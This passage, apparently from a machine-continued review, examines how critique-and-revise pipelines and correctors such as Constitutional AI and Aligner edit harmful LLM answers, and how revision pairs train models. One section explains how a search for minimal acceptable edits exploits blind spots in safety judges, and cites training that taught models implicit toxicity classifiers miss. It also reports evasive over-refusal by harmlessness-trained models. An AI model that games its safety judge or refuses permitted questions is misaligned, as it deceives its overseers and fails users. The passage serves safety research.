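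To decide whether a detail was slanted, the annotators checked whether the other outlets had reported it too. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) applies a similar test to omissions, looking for people or organisations that appear in other reports of an event but not in the one being checked. A reviser who sees only the draft can't make either comparison.

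Wider rewriting has the opposite weakness. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021) describes models that combined reports from politically opposed outlets into one article meant to be neutral. The models removed much of the slanted content, probably because details that only one side reports are easy to spot. But loaded phrases remained almost as common as before, perhaps because they are short and sit inside otherwise neutral sentences.

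The smallest adequate repair therefore depends on the fault, and so does the knowledge a reviser needs to make it.

| Fault | Example | Smallest adequate repair | What the reviser has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded word | A game's design "pilfered from" another | Write "based on" | Little beyond the sentence |
| Presupposition | A politician "exposed as" unprincipled | Write "described as" | Whether the accusation is true |
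| Slanted detail | Candidates collecting email addresses | Delete the clause | What other reports include |
| Omission | A rise in crime after a change in recording | Add a sentence | The missing fact |
| Harm across an answer | Advice to wait out a two-month cough | Replace the advice | Some medicine |

Even the one-word repairs have limits. Pryzant and colleagues point out that the original sentence may not be biased if its presupposition is true, and that a system would need to check facts to know whether it is. Changing "exposed" to "described" also leaves the accusation in the text and attributes it to someone unnamed. That may be right for a politician whose conduct is in dispute, but "Those Norlander people allegedly steal because they are poor" would still present a baseless idea to the reader without contradicting it.

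### Small edits and adversarial examples

An automatic judge makes residual harm more likely, because a search for the smallest edit it accepts is also a search for text it misclassifies. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and one standard definition is the smallest change that flips the classifier's verdict. Minimal-edit revision solves the same optimisation problem when it looks for the smallest change that flips a verdict from "harmful" to "safe", although an attacker wants the text to stay harmful and a reviser does not.

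Let $h(x,y')$ be the harm that a revision $y'$ would actually do, on the same scale as the judge's score $u(x,y')$ and the threshold $\tau$. The judge has a blind spot wherever

$$u(x,y')\le\tau\quad\text{but}\quad h(x,y')>\tau$$

Let $d_{\text{blind}}$ be the distance from the draft to the nearest blind spot, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ the distance to the nearest revision that is both harmless and acceptable to the judge. A perfect search returns the blind spot whenever $d_{\text{blind}}<d_{\text{safe}}$. Texts close to a harmful draft tend to share its harm, so when $d_{\text{safe}}$ is large, there are many closer texts that could be blind spots. If the denial is the nearest harmless revision of the Norlander draft, a perfect search will return a blind spot instead whenever one lies within nine edits.

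The number of nearby texts grows very quickly with the number of words substituted. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a ten-word draft has about 500,000 variants with one word substituted and more than 100 billion with two. Most are nonsense, but the search only has to find one harmful variant that the judge accepts. In the worst case, it doesn't have to edit the draft. Yuan and colleagues' classifier passed many hateful posts as written, so a search for the nearest acceptable revision would return those posts unchanged.

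Real systems usually compare only a few candidates, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmful candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 34% with eight harmful candidates and 92% with 50. A judge tends to make similar errors on similar candidates, so the true chance would rise more slowly.

Developers do use classifiers this way, as Shao and colleagues did to choose between rewrites. *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (2022) describes a rewriting model that is rewarded when a second model predicts less intense hate. One of the paper's tests is whether hate-speech detectors become less confident that the post is hateful. A rewrite that reduces the prejudice would pass this test, but one that only expresses it more politely might pass too.

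Training can teach a model to write harmful text that a judge misses. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers rewarded a model for harmful text that classifiers rated as non-toxic, and the model learned to produce many kinds of implicit toxicity. Because that experiment rewarded harm on purpose, it doesn't show how often an ordinary reviser would learn to do the same.

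A system that generates many full rewrites and keeps the one with the best score can also exploit a faulty judge, but that process doesn't itself favour the draft's claims. Minimal editing penalises every departure from the draft, so when the draft's content is the problem, the penalty favours revisions that still contain it.

### What a sound judge would change

Defenders of minimal editing can blame the judge and the distance measure for these problems. If the judge is sound, the nearest text that it accepts has, by definition, no more harm than $\tau$ allows. For the Norlander draft, that text would be the denial. A distance measure that counted only the loss of sound content would also help, because dropping a false claim would then add nothing to the distance. The excess distance for computer code similarly counts only unnecessary changes.

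The reply is correct, but it implies that closeness to the draft contributes nothing to safety. The judge alone determines which texts are safe, and the distance measure is only used to choose among them. The reply also removes any limit on the size of an edit, since the nearest safe text may share almost nothing with the draft. It therefore can't justify requiring a revision to preserve a fixed minimum of the draft, as some fact-correction systems do.

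It also depends on a judge that developers don't yet have. The best system Gajewska and colleagues tested still missed a quarter of the implicit hate in single sentences written about a known group. A judge of whole answers would also have to detect missing facts, and would need enough medical knowledge to identify what is wrong with the advice about the cough.

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ could make up for some of a judge's errors. A system penalized for every change tends to make only the edits needed to score just below $\tau$, where a small error by the judge is enough to let harm through. A lower $\tau$ leaves a margin for such errors, but also makes the judge reject more harmless text. The margin gives no protection against harm the judge misses entirely. If the judge scores the cough answer as completely harmless, the answer will pass at any threshold.

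## How do critique-and-revise pipelines correct harmful answers?

A critique-and-revise pipeline takes a model's draft, checks it for harm and produces a revision. Developers either train a model on the revisions or run a corrector on each answer before the user sees it. In systems published since 2022, judges usually rate the revisions as less harmful than the drafts. But most of these systems never ask for small changes, and the one that asks for them most explicitly still often makes large changes.

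### From a harmful draft to a training example

The best-known pipeline is *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It trained a model to be less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers wrote 16 principles about what to avoid and had a model apply them to its own drafts.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" starts with a 52-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. The model answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a model wrote the rest. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app that will do it.

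The model then follows a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes in its critique that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Following another instruction, it rewrites the answer without the harmful content and advises against hacking for the same two reasons.

The pipeline replaces the draft with this revision and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. Each round uses one of the 16 principles, chosen at random. The principles range from harm in general to narrower subjects such as sexism or suitability for children. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so Bai and colleagues added worked examples of both to the prompt.

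Finally, they took a fresh model that had only been trained to predict text and fine-tuned it on the revisions from every round. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts to keep the model useful. The fine-tuning data did not include the drafts or the critiques.

In conversations with crowd workers, this model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It became less harmful than the latter only after a second stage of training. In that stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues describe the revisions mainly as a way to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.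 The second stage compares two new answers, so Constitutional AI never trains on a draft paired with its own revision.

### What the instructions ask for

None of the 16 revision instructions asks the model to change as little as possible. Eight tell it to rewrite the answer, and three ask for a new answer or version. Two tell it to address harmful assumptions in what the user wrote, which it can't do by deleting words.

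In the hacking example, the revision is almost a full rewrite when measured by word edits. It is 24 edits from the draft, and the maximum for texts of those lengths is 25. The alignment with the fewest edits keeps only the word "an".

The random choice of principle could affect how the model revises the Norlander draft. A model told to remove toxic content might only replace "rats", while one told to address the user's assumptions must dispute the idea that Norlanders steal. With four independent draws from 16 principles, the chance of getting at least one of the two instructions about assumptions is about 41%. The model may also dispute the premise without being told to. In the hacking example, the revision did more than remove the name of the app.

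### What repetition and criticism add

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with preference models trained on human choices. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions. Helpfulness scores fell, but a combined score rose. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable, because removing instructions for shoplifting makes an answer less useful to someone who asked for them. Bai and colleagues warn that higher scores are less reliable. When they read samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements.

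One of their samples shows what the later rounds do. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives practical tips. The first revision removes the tips, advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", but the second revision makes ten more word edits, mostly to add that assistance programmes can "help cover the cost of groceries". The third revision condemns theft more strongly. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, so the fourth revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal.

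A minimal editor would have stopped after the first revision, but the pipeline has no step for leaving a good answer alone. Because the principles change from round to round, a later round can also undo what an earlier one added. This does little damage when the aim is a varied set of harmless answers. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores, but they valued the more varied revisions because reinforcement learning benefits from a model that tries different things.

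Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking for a revision directly. Small models' revisions scored better for harmlessness when a critique came first, but the difference was barely noticeable with large models. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revisions that followed were good. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

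Inaccurate critiques matter more for minimal edits than for full rewrites. A model that writes a new answer can ignore a bad critique if it recognises that the request is harmful, but a model that changes only what the critique identifies will leave in anything the critique missed. In the shoplifting sample, the first critique correctly identifies the advice on theft as harmful, but it also faults the draft for recommending items that petty thieves often target, such as sweets and gum. An editor who acted only on that second criticism would have changed the list of goods and kept the instructions.

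### Answers that avoid the question

"I can't answer that" is a harmless answer, so training that rewards only harmlessness can produce a model that says little else. This happened to an earlier Anthropic model trained on human ratings. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

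The revisions in Constitutional AI were rarely evasive, and the final model almost never was. When asked "Why are Muslims terrorists?", the earlier model declined to respond. The final model called the idea a harmful and inaccurate stereotype and explained that the vast majority of Muslims are peaceful. The denial in the Norlander example is the same kind of correction, and edit distance doesn't distinguish that denial from a refusal.

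The new model's higher harmlessness ratings partly reflect a change in what the raters were looking for. Bai and colleagues had told the crowd workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, whereas the earlier model had learned from raters without that instruction.

Too much reinforcement learning made the model respond harshly to harmful prompts or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers. Bai and colleagues reduced this behavior by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers and by making the preference model's training labels less extreme.

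### The cheapest route between two answers

Constitutional AI trains a model on finished revisions, whereas *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write out the edits. The method starts with a situation, a bad response and a good response. Dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind edit distance, finds a minimal chain of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the bad response into the good one. A program puts the chain into words, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learns to produce the chain and then the good response.

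The chain with the lowest total weight depends on the weight of each kind of edit. Suppose the model has to turn the Norlander draft into the denial. If every edit has a weight of 1, the lowest total is 10, whether or not the chain keeps the word "steal". If a replacement has a weight of 2 and the other edits have a weight of 1, a chain that keeps "steal" totals 17 and one that discards it totals 19. Liu and colleagues ran the calculation with five sets of weights, which gave them several chains for the same pair and so more training examples.

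Liu and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the shortest chain of edits from each bad response to a good one, but even the shortest chain can change much of the text. They took their pairs from existing datasets, in which the good responses were not edits of the bad ones. Moral Stories contains a moral and an immoral action for the same situation, MIC contains different chatbot answers to the same question, and the part of the ETHICS dataset they used contains good and bad excuses for refusing everyday requests.

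In the main test, 297 people rated how much each edited response improved on the original in alignment with human values, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to an extreme extent). The table includes InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on good and bad responses | 2.48 | 2.88 | 2.11 |
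| GPT-2 fine-tuned on good responses only | 2.70 | 2.51 | 3.90 |
| GPT-2 trained on edit chains | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| Edit chains, then reinforcement learning | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| InstructGPT with a prompt | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |

The usual comparison, 2.48 against 3.80 on Moral Stories, overstates the benefit of the edit chains because the plain model was trained on both moral and immoral responses. A model trained only on moral responses is a fairer baseline. The edit chains still did much better than that baseline on Moral Stories and MIC, but no better on ETHICS.

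Reinforcement learning raised the ratings on all three datasets, but it didn't reward small edits. After training on the chains, GPT-2 often gave generic responses that had little to do with the situation. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to distinguish responses that fit the situation from good responses to other situations, and used its score as the reward. Raters' coherence scores on Moral Stories rose from 4.37 to 5.26.

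Another experiment comes closer to isolating the value of the edits. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the model to turn bad responses into good ones without writing out the chain of edits. It did substantially worse than the version that wrote them out on two datasets that neither had trained on, especially early in training. So spelling out the changes seems to help a small model learn to correct bad responses, even when the changes are large.

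Unlike a full rewrite, the chain also gives people steps to adjust when a correction fails. A person can change one step, sometimes a single word, and the model completes the rest. On failed cases from Moral Stories, corrections made this way had an average rating of 5.28, compared with 4.56 when people rewrote the prompt for InstructGPT.

The ratings also varied with the raters' politics. On a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, each step towards Republican was associated with a rating about 0.16 points lower for the best version of the system. A developer who recruited different raters might have set a different standard for an acceptable correction.

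### Teaching a corrector to copy first

Aligner, the corrector that Ji and colleagues trained, can work on the answers of any model. They justify its loss by treating the two models as one system, $\pi'$, in which the original model $\pi_\theta$ writes a draft and the corrector $\mu_\phi$ revises it. The system could reach a corrected answer $y_c$ from many possible drafts $y_k$, so its total probability is at least the contribution from the one draft $y_o$ in the training data:

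$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)=\sum_k\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_k,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\;\ge\;\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\le\;-\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$$

The last term doesn't involve the corrector. The corrector's loss is the average of the term before it, $-\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)$, so reducing that loss lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. Neither formula contains an edit distance, so if the corrector makes small changes, it learned to do so from its training examples.

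GPT-4 wrote the largest share of the corrections in those examples, and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote a smaller share. Both had instructions to make "as few modifications as possible" and to add no new information. Human annotators instead wrote a harmless answer first, then a correction that was also helpful.

However, the worked example in those instructions is not a minimal edit. A user wants to embarrass someone in revenge. The draft sensibly advises the user to stop dwelling on the incident, then lists ways to humiliate and annoy the other person. The sample correction replaces nearly everything with new advice about confidence and positive actions. By my word count, the edit distance would be 66 out of a possible 71, whereas deleting the draft's second sentence would have removed the list in 44 edits.

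 GPT-4 and Llama therefore had an instruction to change little and an example that changed almost everything.

Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy answers, a stage they call a warm-up. They varied the amount of copying and measured helpfulness and harmlessness on two question sets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The warm-up improved the final corrector and worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 copied answers, but they couldn't identify a single best amount.

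They tested the finished correctors on 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Judges, mostly GPT-4, compared each corrected answer with the original, and the reported gain is

$$\omega=\frac{N_w-N_l}{N_w+N_l+N_e}\times100\%$$

where $N_w$, $N_l$ and $N_e$ count the corrected answer's wins, losses and draws. A gain of 20% therefore means that wins exceeded losses by a fifth of all comparisons, not that the answers became 20% safer.

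The 7-billion-parameter corrector gained 23.8% in harmlessness on average. For helpfulness, the body of the paper reports a gain of 21.9%, but the abstract reports 68.9%. The two figures appear to come from different tests. The 21.9% figure matches the average helpfulness gain on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, so it is the relevant one for correcting harmful answers. The 68.9% figure matches the average gain in empathy and reasoning on two sets of ordinary dialogues.

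The corrector improved harmlessness most when the original answers were worst. On HarmfulQA, the gain was 70.7% for answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but only 4.1% for answers from Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a good deal of it. GPT-4 judged the answers and also wrote many of the training corrections, so it may have favoured the style the corrector learned from it. Human judges gave similar results for a smaller corrector, which makes this less of a concern.

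Ji and colleagues also used Constitutional AI's prompts to have four models revise their own answers without further training. The table compares the gains with Aligner's.

| Model that wrote the draft | Helpfulness: Constitutional AI prompts | Helpfulness: Aligner | Harmlessness: Constitutional AI prompts | Harmlessness: Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 9.7% | 26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | 20.0% | 36.6% | 24.1% | 58.9% |
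| Beaver-7B | 5.0% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5% | 17.8% | 27.4% | 19.5% |

Aligner did better than the prompts in most cases, but the prompts made Llama2-13B-Chat's answers less harmful and GPT-4's answers more helpful than Aligner did. The comparison doesn't show that smaller edits are safer, because Aligner differs from the prompts in its training as well as its instructions.

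### How large Aligner's corrections are

Many of Aligner's corrections were large, as the change in answer length shows. Claude 2's answers averaged 26 units of text before correction and 90 afterwards, so the corrections inserted, on average, more than twice as much text as the original answers contained. GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 80 to 128, while Llama2-70B-Chat's shrank from 286 to 210.

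Much of the growth came from the corrector adding explanations and warnings to short refusals. Ji and colleagues count this as an improvement in helpfulness, although they had instructed GPT-4 not to add new information.

An unchanged length also doesn't rule out a full rewrite. Alpaca-7B's answers hardly changed in length on average, but when Alpaca listed ways to hurt someone without being arrested, the corrector dropped the list and recommended respectful communication. In other cases the corrector copied much of the original answer. Given a friendly answer from Llama2-70B-Chat about a home-made shelf, a larger version of Aligner kept the first three sentences word for word, but over-corrected by replacing a clear ending with a long, rambling one.

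### Training a model on the corrected answers

Ji and colleagues also trained models on Aligner's corrections, and their results help show whether revisions can make the model itself safe. They fine-tuned a model on the corrected answers alone, or treated each correction and its draft as a preference pair. The table gives average gains over the original model on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. "Reward model" means reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the pairs.

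| Model and training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, reward model | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B, SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B, reward model | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B, DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |

Every method made the models much less harmful, so training on revisions can change a model's own behaviour. But only SFT improved helpfulness in every case, and DPO reduced it for both models. Ji and colleagues attribute the drops in helpfulness to cautious answers that contain little information, and note that a model can become safer simply by refusing.

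Ji and colleagues did not compare small corrections with large ones, so these results don't show whether the size of the corrections mattered. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues address that question more directly with minimally revised pairs.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects each sentence as it appears. The original model writes one sentence, the corrector either copies or rewrites it, and the original model continues from the result. To produce training examples, GPT-4 and two other large models edited sentences under the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good". Improving neutral sentences isn't minimal editing, because they have no fault to correct.

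A minimal change to one sentence can greatly change the rest of the answer. If the corrector replaces the opening of a recipe for poison with a warning, the original model continues from the warning and may never write the recipe. The final answer may then share nothing with the one the model would have written alone.

This could also help with harm spread across an answer, but only if the corrector catches it early. A corrector that checks one sentence at a time, with only the earlier sentences for context, might copy all of the advice about the two-month cough.

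The abstract reports gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness for a 2-billion-parameter corrector working on Llama2-70B-Chat. Both figures come from round 7 of correction. The helpfulness gain peaked at 76.1% in round 3 and fell to 9.9% by round 10, as the answers became wordy. In six of the seven rounds before round 7, GPT-4 judged the corrected answers more harmful than the originals on balance, by as much as 32.7%. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to an unstable evaluation. If they are right, the 36.0% harmlessness gain is also uncertain, and a developer would need some way to choose when to stop correcting.

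### Corrections that never started from a draft

Campbell and colleagues built a corrector from adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer can switch on inside a larger model. One adapter, the router, classifies the harm in an answer as profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or general harm. It then activates another adapter trained to correct that kind of harm. The adapters reuse calculations the main model already made, so checking a long conversation takes much less time than with conventional adapters.

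Campbell and colleagues took their "corrections" from safe answers in three existing datasets. BeaverTails has several answers to each prompt, some safe and some unsafe, and they paired every unsafe answer with every safe one. A prompt with three unsafe answers and two safe ones therefore yields six "corrections", two for each unsafe answer. SafeRLHF has two answers per prompt, and they kept the prompts where exactly one was safe.

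Each pair built from HarmfulQA combines the first reply from a harmful conversation with the first reply from a harmless one. In one pair, a user asks for help with a question about psychology. The unsafe reply begins to explain how to manipulate someone, while the reply used as its correction simply offers to help and asks what the user wants to know.

Training on such pairs does little to teach a corrector to copy from the draft. The safe answer shares the draft's topic but not its wording, so the draft serves mainly as an example of what kind of answer to avoid. The training prompt includes an instruction to write a version without the harm, but no instruction to preserve the rest.

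Two language models judged the corrected answers against the harmful originals. IBM's Granite models did well both with and without the adapters. On SafeRLHF, one judge preferred the corrections from the plain 2-billion-parameter Granite model, given only a prompt, in at least 93% of comparisons for every kind of harm. The full system with a trained router won between 76% and 99%. The adapters' main advantages are therefore speed and the option to add or remove a kind of correction, not safer answers.

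The test is also easy to pass, because almost any polite reply should beat a harmful one. The judges looked at one kind of harm at a time, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this may not show whether the correction is relevant to the prompt. A stock refusal might therefore score well.

### How much of the draft each system keeps

The five systems ask for different things, and only two of them measured the size of their edits.

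| System | Source of the corrections | Request for small changes | Measurement of edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The model revises its own draft | None in the 16 instructions | None |
| Second Thoughts | Separate good and bad responses | Cheapest chain between the two | Used to build the chains, not to evaluate corrections |
| Aligner | People and models revise drafts | Yes, for the models | In an experiment on controlling the corrector |
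| Stream Aligner | Models revise single sentences | Only for good sentences | In a similar experiment |
| Campbell and colleagues | Separate safe and unsafe answers | None | None |

Ji and colleagues measured how much a corrector changed a draft by dividing the edit distance between the draft and its correction, in tokens, by the draft's length. They compared the corrector's internal activity when it copied an answer and when it corrected one, and extracted the difference as a direction. Adding more of this direction while the corrector was writing made it change more of the draft, and subtracting it made the corrector copy. The relationship between the amount added and the amount changed was nearly linear, with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. Lou and colleagues found a similar relationship in a version of Stream Aligner for mathematics.

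A developer could therefore set how much a corrector changes a draft, much as the learning rate controlled how cautiously grammar correctors edited. Neither group reported how harmful the answers were at each setting. Measuring this would show directly how much harm remains when the same corrector makes smaller edits to the same drafts.

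## Does a small difference between two answers give a clearer training signal?

Ji and colleagues did not vary the size of Aligner's corrections, but there is reason to expect small ones to work better in training, whether or not the draft is worth preserving. When two answers are nearly identical, comparing them isolates what made one better. Experiments on general ability and factual accuracy support this for methods that compare the revision with the draft, but not for training on the revision alone. None of these experiments used harmful drafts.

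### The credit-assignment argument

A preference pair records which of two answers is better, but not why. If the answers differ in length, tone, structure and accuracy, training can tie the preference to any of these, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an answer earned the preference. If the answers differ in only one respect, training can tie the preference only to that difference.

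Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, divide the difference $Y$ between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people actually prefer, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ covers shallow features that happen to accompany it in the data, such as frequent use of a particular word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A model that learns $Y_s$ scores better in training without giving better answers. $Y_n$ increases the number of examples the model needs but doesn't mislead it. After a perfect minimal edit, the two answers would differ only in $Y_p$.

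If a developer pairs the Norlander draft with the denial, the better answer drops the insult, the explanation and the premise, but it also opens with "Nothing shows that". If many of the better answers open that way, the model can reduce its loss by using the phrase more often, whether or not there is anything to deny. Pairing the draft with the one-word edit avoids this problem because the edit only replaces "rats" with "people". But the claim that Norlanders steal by nature appears in both answers, so this pair doesn't train the model to drop it.

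DPO can greatly amplify small differences between the two groups of answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that would result if training minimised the DPO loss perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an answer $y$ among the winning and losing answers. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer that is 10% more common among the winners gains a factor of about 2.6 over one that is equally common in both groups, whatever the reason for the difference. The derivation assumes that winners and losers are independent, which isn't true of a revision and its draft, so it is only a rough guide.

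*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the same argument as *RLHF-V*. It describes a reward model trained on rewrites in which a language model changes one quality of an answer and as little else as possible. This resembles counterfactually augmented data, in which people edit an example just enough to change its label. Other researchers prefer pairs that are far apart in quality. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes this disagreement and proposes choosing the losing answers according to how the model needs to change, rather than for similarity or contrast.

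### Revisions compared with fresh answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built their four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts on a broad range of subjects. Two sets pair Llama's draft with an answer by GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, which revised the draft in one set (a method they call CLAIR) and wrote a fresh answer in the other. In the remaining two sets, a judge chose the better of two answers, both by Llama in one set and both by other models in the other. Comparing revisions with fresh answers is the most useful here, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer in both sets.

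They trained Llama on each set in five ways, including SFT on the better answers and DPO. Because DPO can make even the better answer less likely (likelihood displacement), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed anchored preference optimization (APO), which also specifies the direction in which each probability should move. With $r(a)=\beta\,\Delta(a)$, the loss for the variant called APO-zero is

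$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(r(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(r(y_l)\big)$$

The first term falls only when the better answer becomes more likely, and the second only when the worse answer becomes less likely. Each term also has its own weight in training, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest when $r$ is 0. Suppose $r$ is 0 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one. DPO uses the same weight, 0.047, to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. APO-zero uses 0.25 for the better answer and 0.045 for the worse one, so it now mostly raises the likelihood of the better answer, which has not yet changed.

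APO-zero is meant for pairs whose better answer improves on what the model would write. In the set from other models, about 80% of the better answers came from models weaker than Llama, so making them more likely could make Llama worse. APO-down is meant for such pairs and makes both answers less likely, especially the worse one. The fifth method, KTO-pair, resembles APO-zero but measures each answer's change against how much the model has changed overall.

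The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge and other subjects. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the model after each of 18 passes through the data. The table gives the average change in percentage points over those tests, first on the June 2024 version of the benchmark and then on the August version. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

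| Better answer in each pair | SFT | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | −0.91 / +0.92 | −1.68 / +2.77 | +0.79 / +2.92 | +2.93 / +4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |
| GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer | +0.49 / +2.73 | −6.94 / −4.40 | −5.21 / +0.50 | −2.72 / −12.02 | −12.51 / +0.16 |
| The better of two Llama answers | −0.91 / +2.55 | +0.56 / +2.71 | −0.51 / +1.13 | +0.02 / +2.19 | +1.60 / +3.06 |
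| The better of two answers by other models | −1.63 / +0.42 | −0.74 / +2.85 | −2.89 / +1.18 | −1.99 / +1.26 | +0.64 / +3.52 |

Revised pairs with APO-zero gave the best average on both versions. The best single result, a gain of 7.65 points, closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. But that was the best of 18 scores on the test itself, so the average gain of 2.93 is a better guide to what a developer could expect.

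The results for GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers are the best evidence for the credit-assignment argument. As SFT targets, these answers raised Llama's scores and did better than the revisions on both versions, so poor quality doesn't explain why they usually did harm when training contrasted them with Llama's drafts. Four methods use pairs, and each was tested on two versions. Revisions did better than fresh answers in seven of those eight comparisons.

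That advantage comes from comparing the revision with the draft, which SFT doesn't involve. This experiment therefore doesn't support keeping revisions close to the drafts when a developer trains on revisions alone, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. However, one of the SFT results may be a copying error, because on the June version the results for revisions and for Llama's own better answers are identical, including the maximum and the standard deviation.

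Revised pairs also did not do well with every loss. With DPO, the most familiar one, they lowered the average score on one version of MixEval-Hard and raised it on the other. Pairs of Llama's own answers did slightly better on the first version and about as well on the second. They also did better on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary requests and adjusts for their length. The largest gain there was 7.63 points with Llama's own pairs and 5.08 with revised pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trusted MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers.

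The revisions also averaged about 1,100 character edits from the drafts, so they were not very small. In one example, Llama's answer about a table of restaurants said two of the five were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three, but also reworded most of the answer and added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The experiment didn't compare smaller and larger revisions of the same draft, so the results don't show that the smallest possible edit is best.

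Training on the revised pairs moved the model towards the revisions, but on held-out examples it still assigned a higher probability to the original drafts. With harmful drafts, the same outcome would leave the harmful answer more likely than its correction. MixEval-Hard measures knowledge and reasoning, so a model's score wouldn't reveal this.

### The quality of the better answer

Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the better answer in a pair matters more than the contrast between the two answers. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose only earlier fine-tuning was SFT. A separate reward model scored several answers to each prompt, so they could vary the quality of the better answer independently of the score gap between the better and worse answers.

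Improving the better answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by pairing the same better answers with worse ones raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly teaches a model to resemble the better answer.

These experiments don't directly contradict D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, because a small gap in quality isn't the same as a small difference in wording. Deleting one "not" can make good advice dangerous, and two equally good essays may have few words in common. If anything, the results are reassuring about pairs with a narrow gap in quality, although Pan and colleagues point out that DPO can learn little when the winning and losing answers are almost the same overall.

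For harmful drafts, their main finding is that an edit that leaves some of the harm in place produces a poor "better" answer, and the model may learn to write answers that are just as poor. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), however, reports that training can succeed even when the better answer is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers and can surpass both.

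These views would predict different results for the Norlander revision that blames poverty. It is better than the draft but still assumes that Norlanders steal. A model that learns from the direction of the change might go on to drop that assumption too, while one that learns to resemble the better answer will blame poverty. Neither paper tests a case like this.

### Corrections to single phrases

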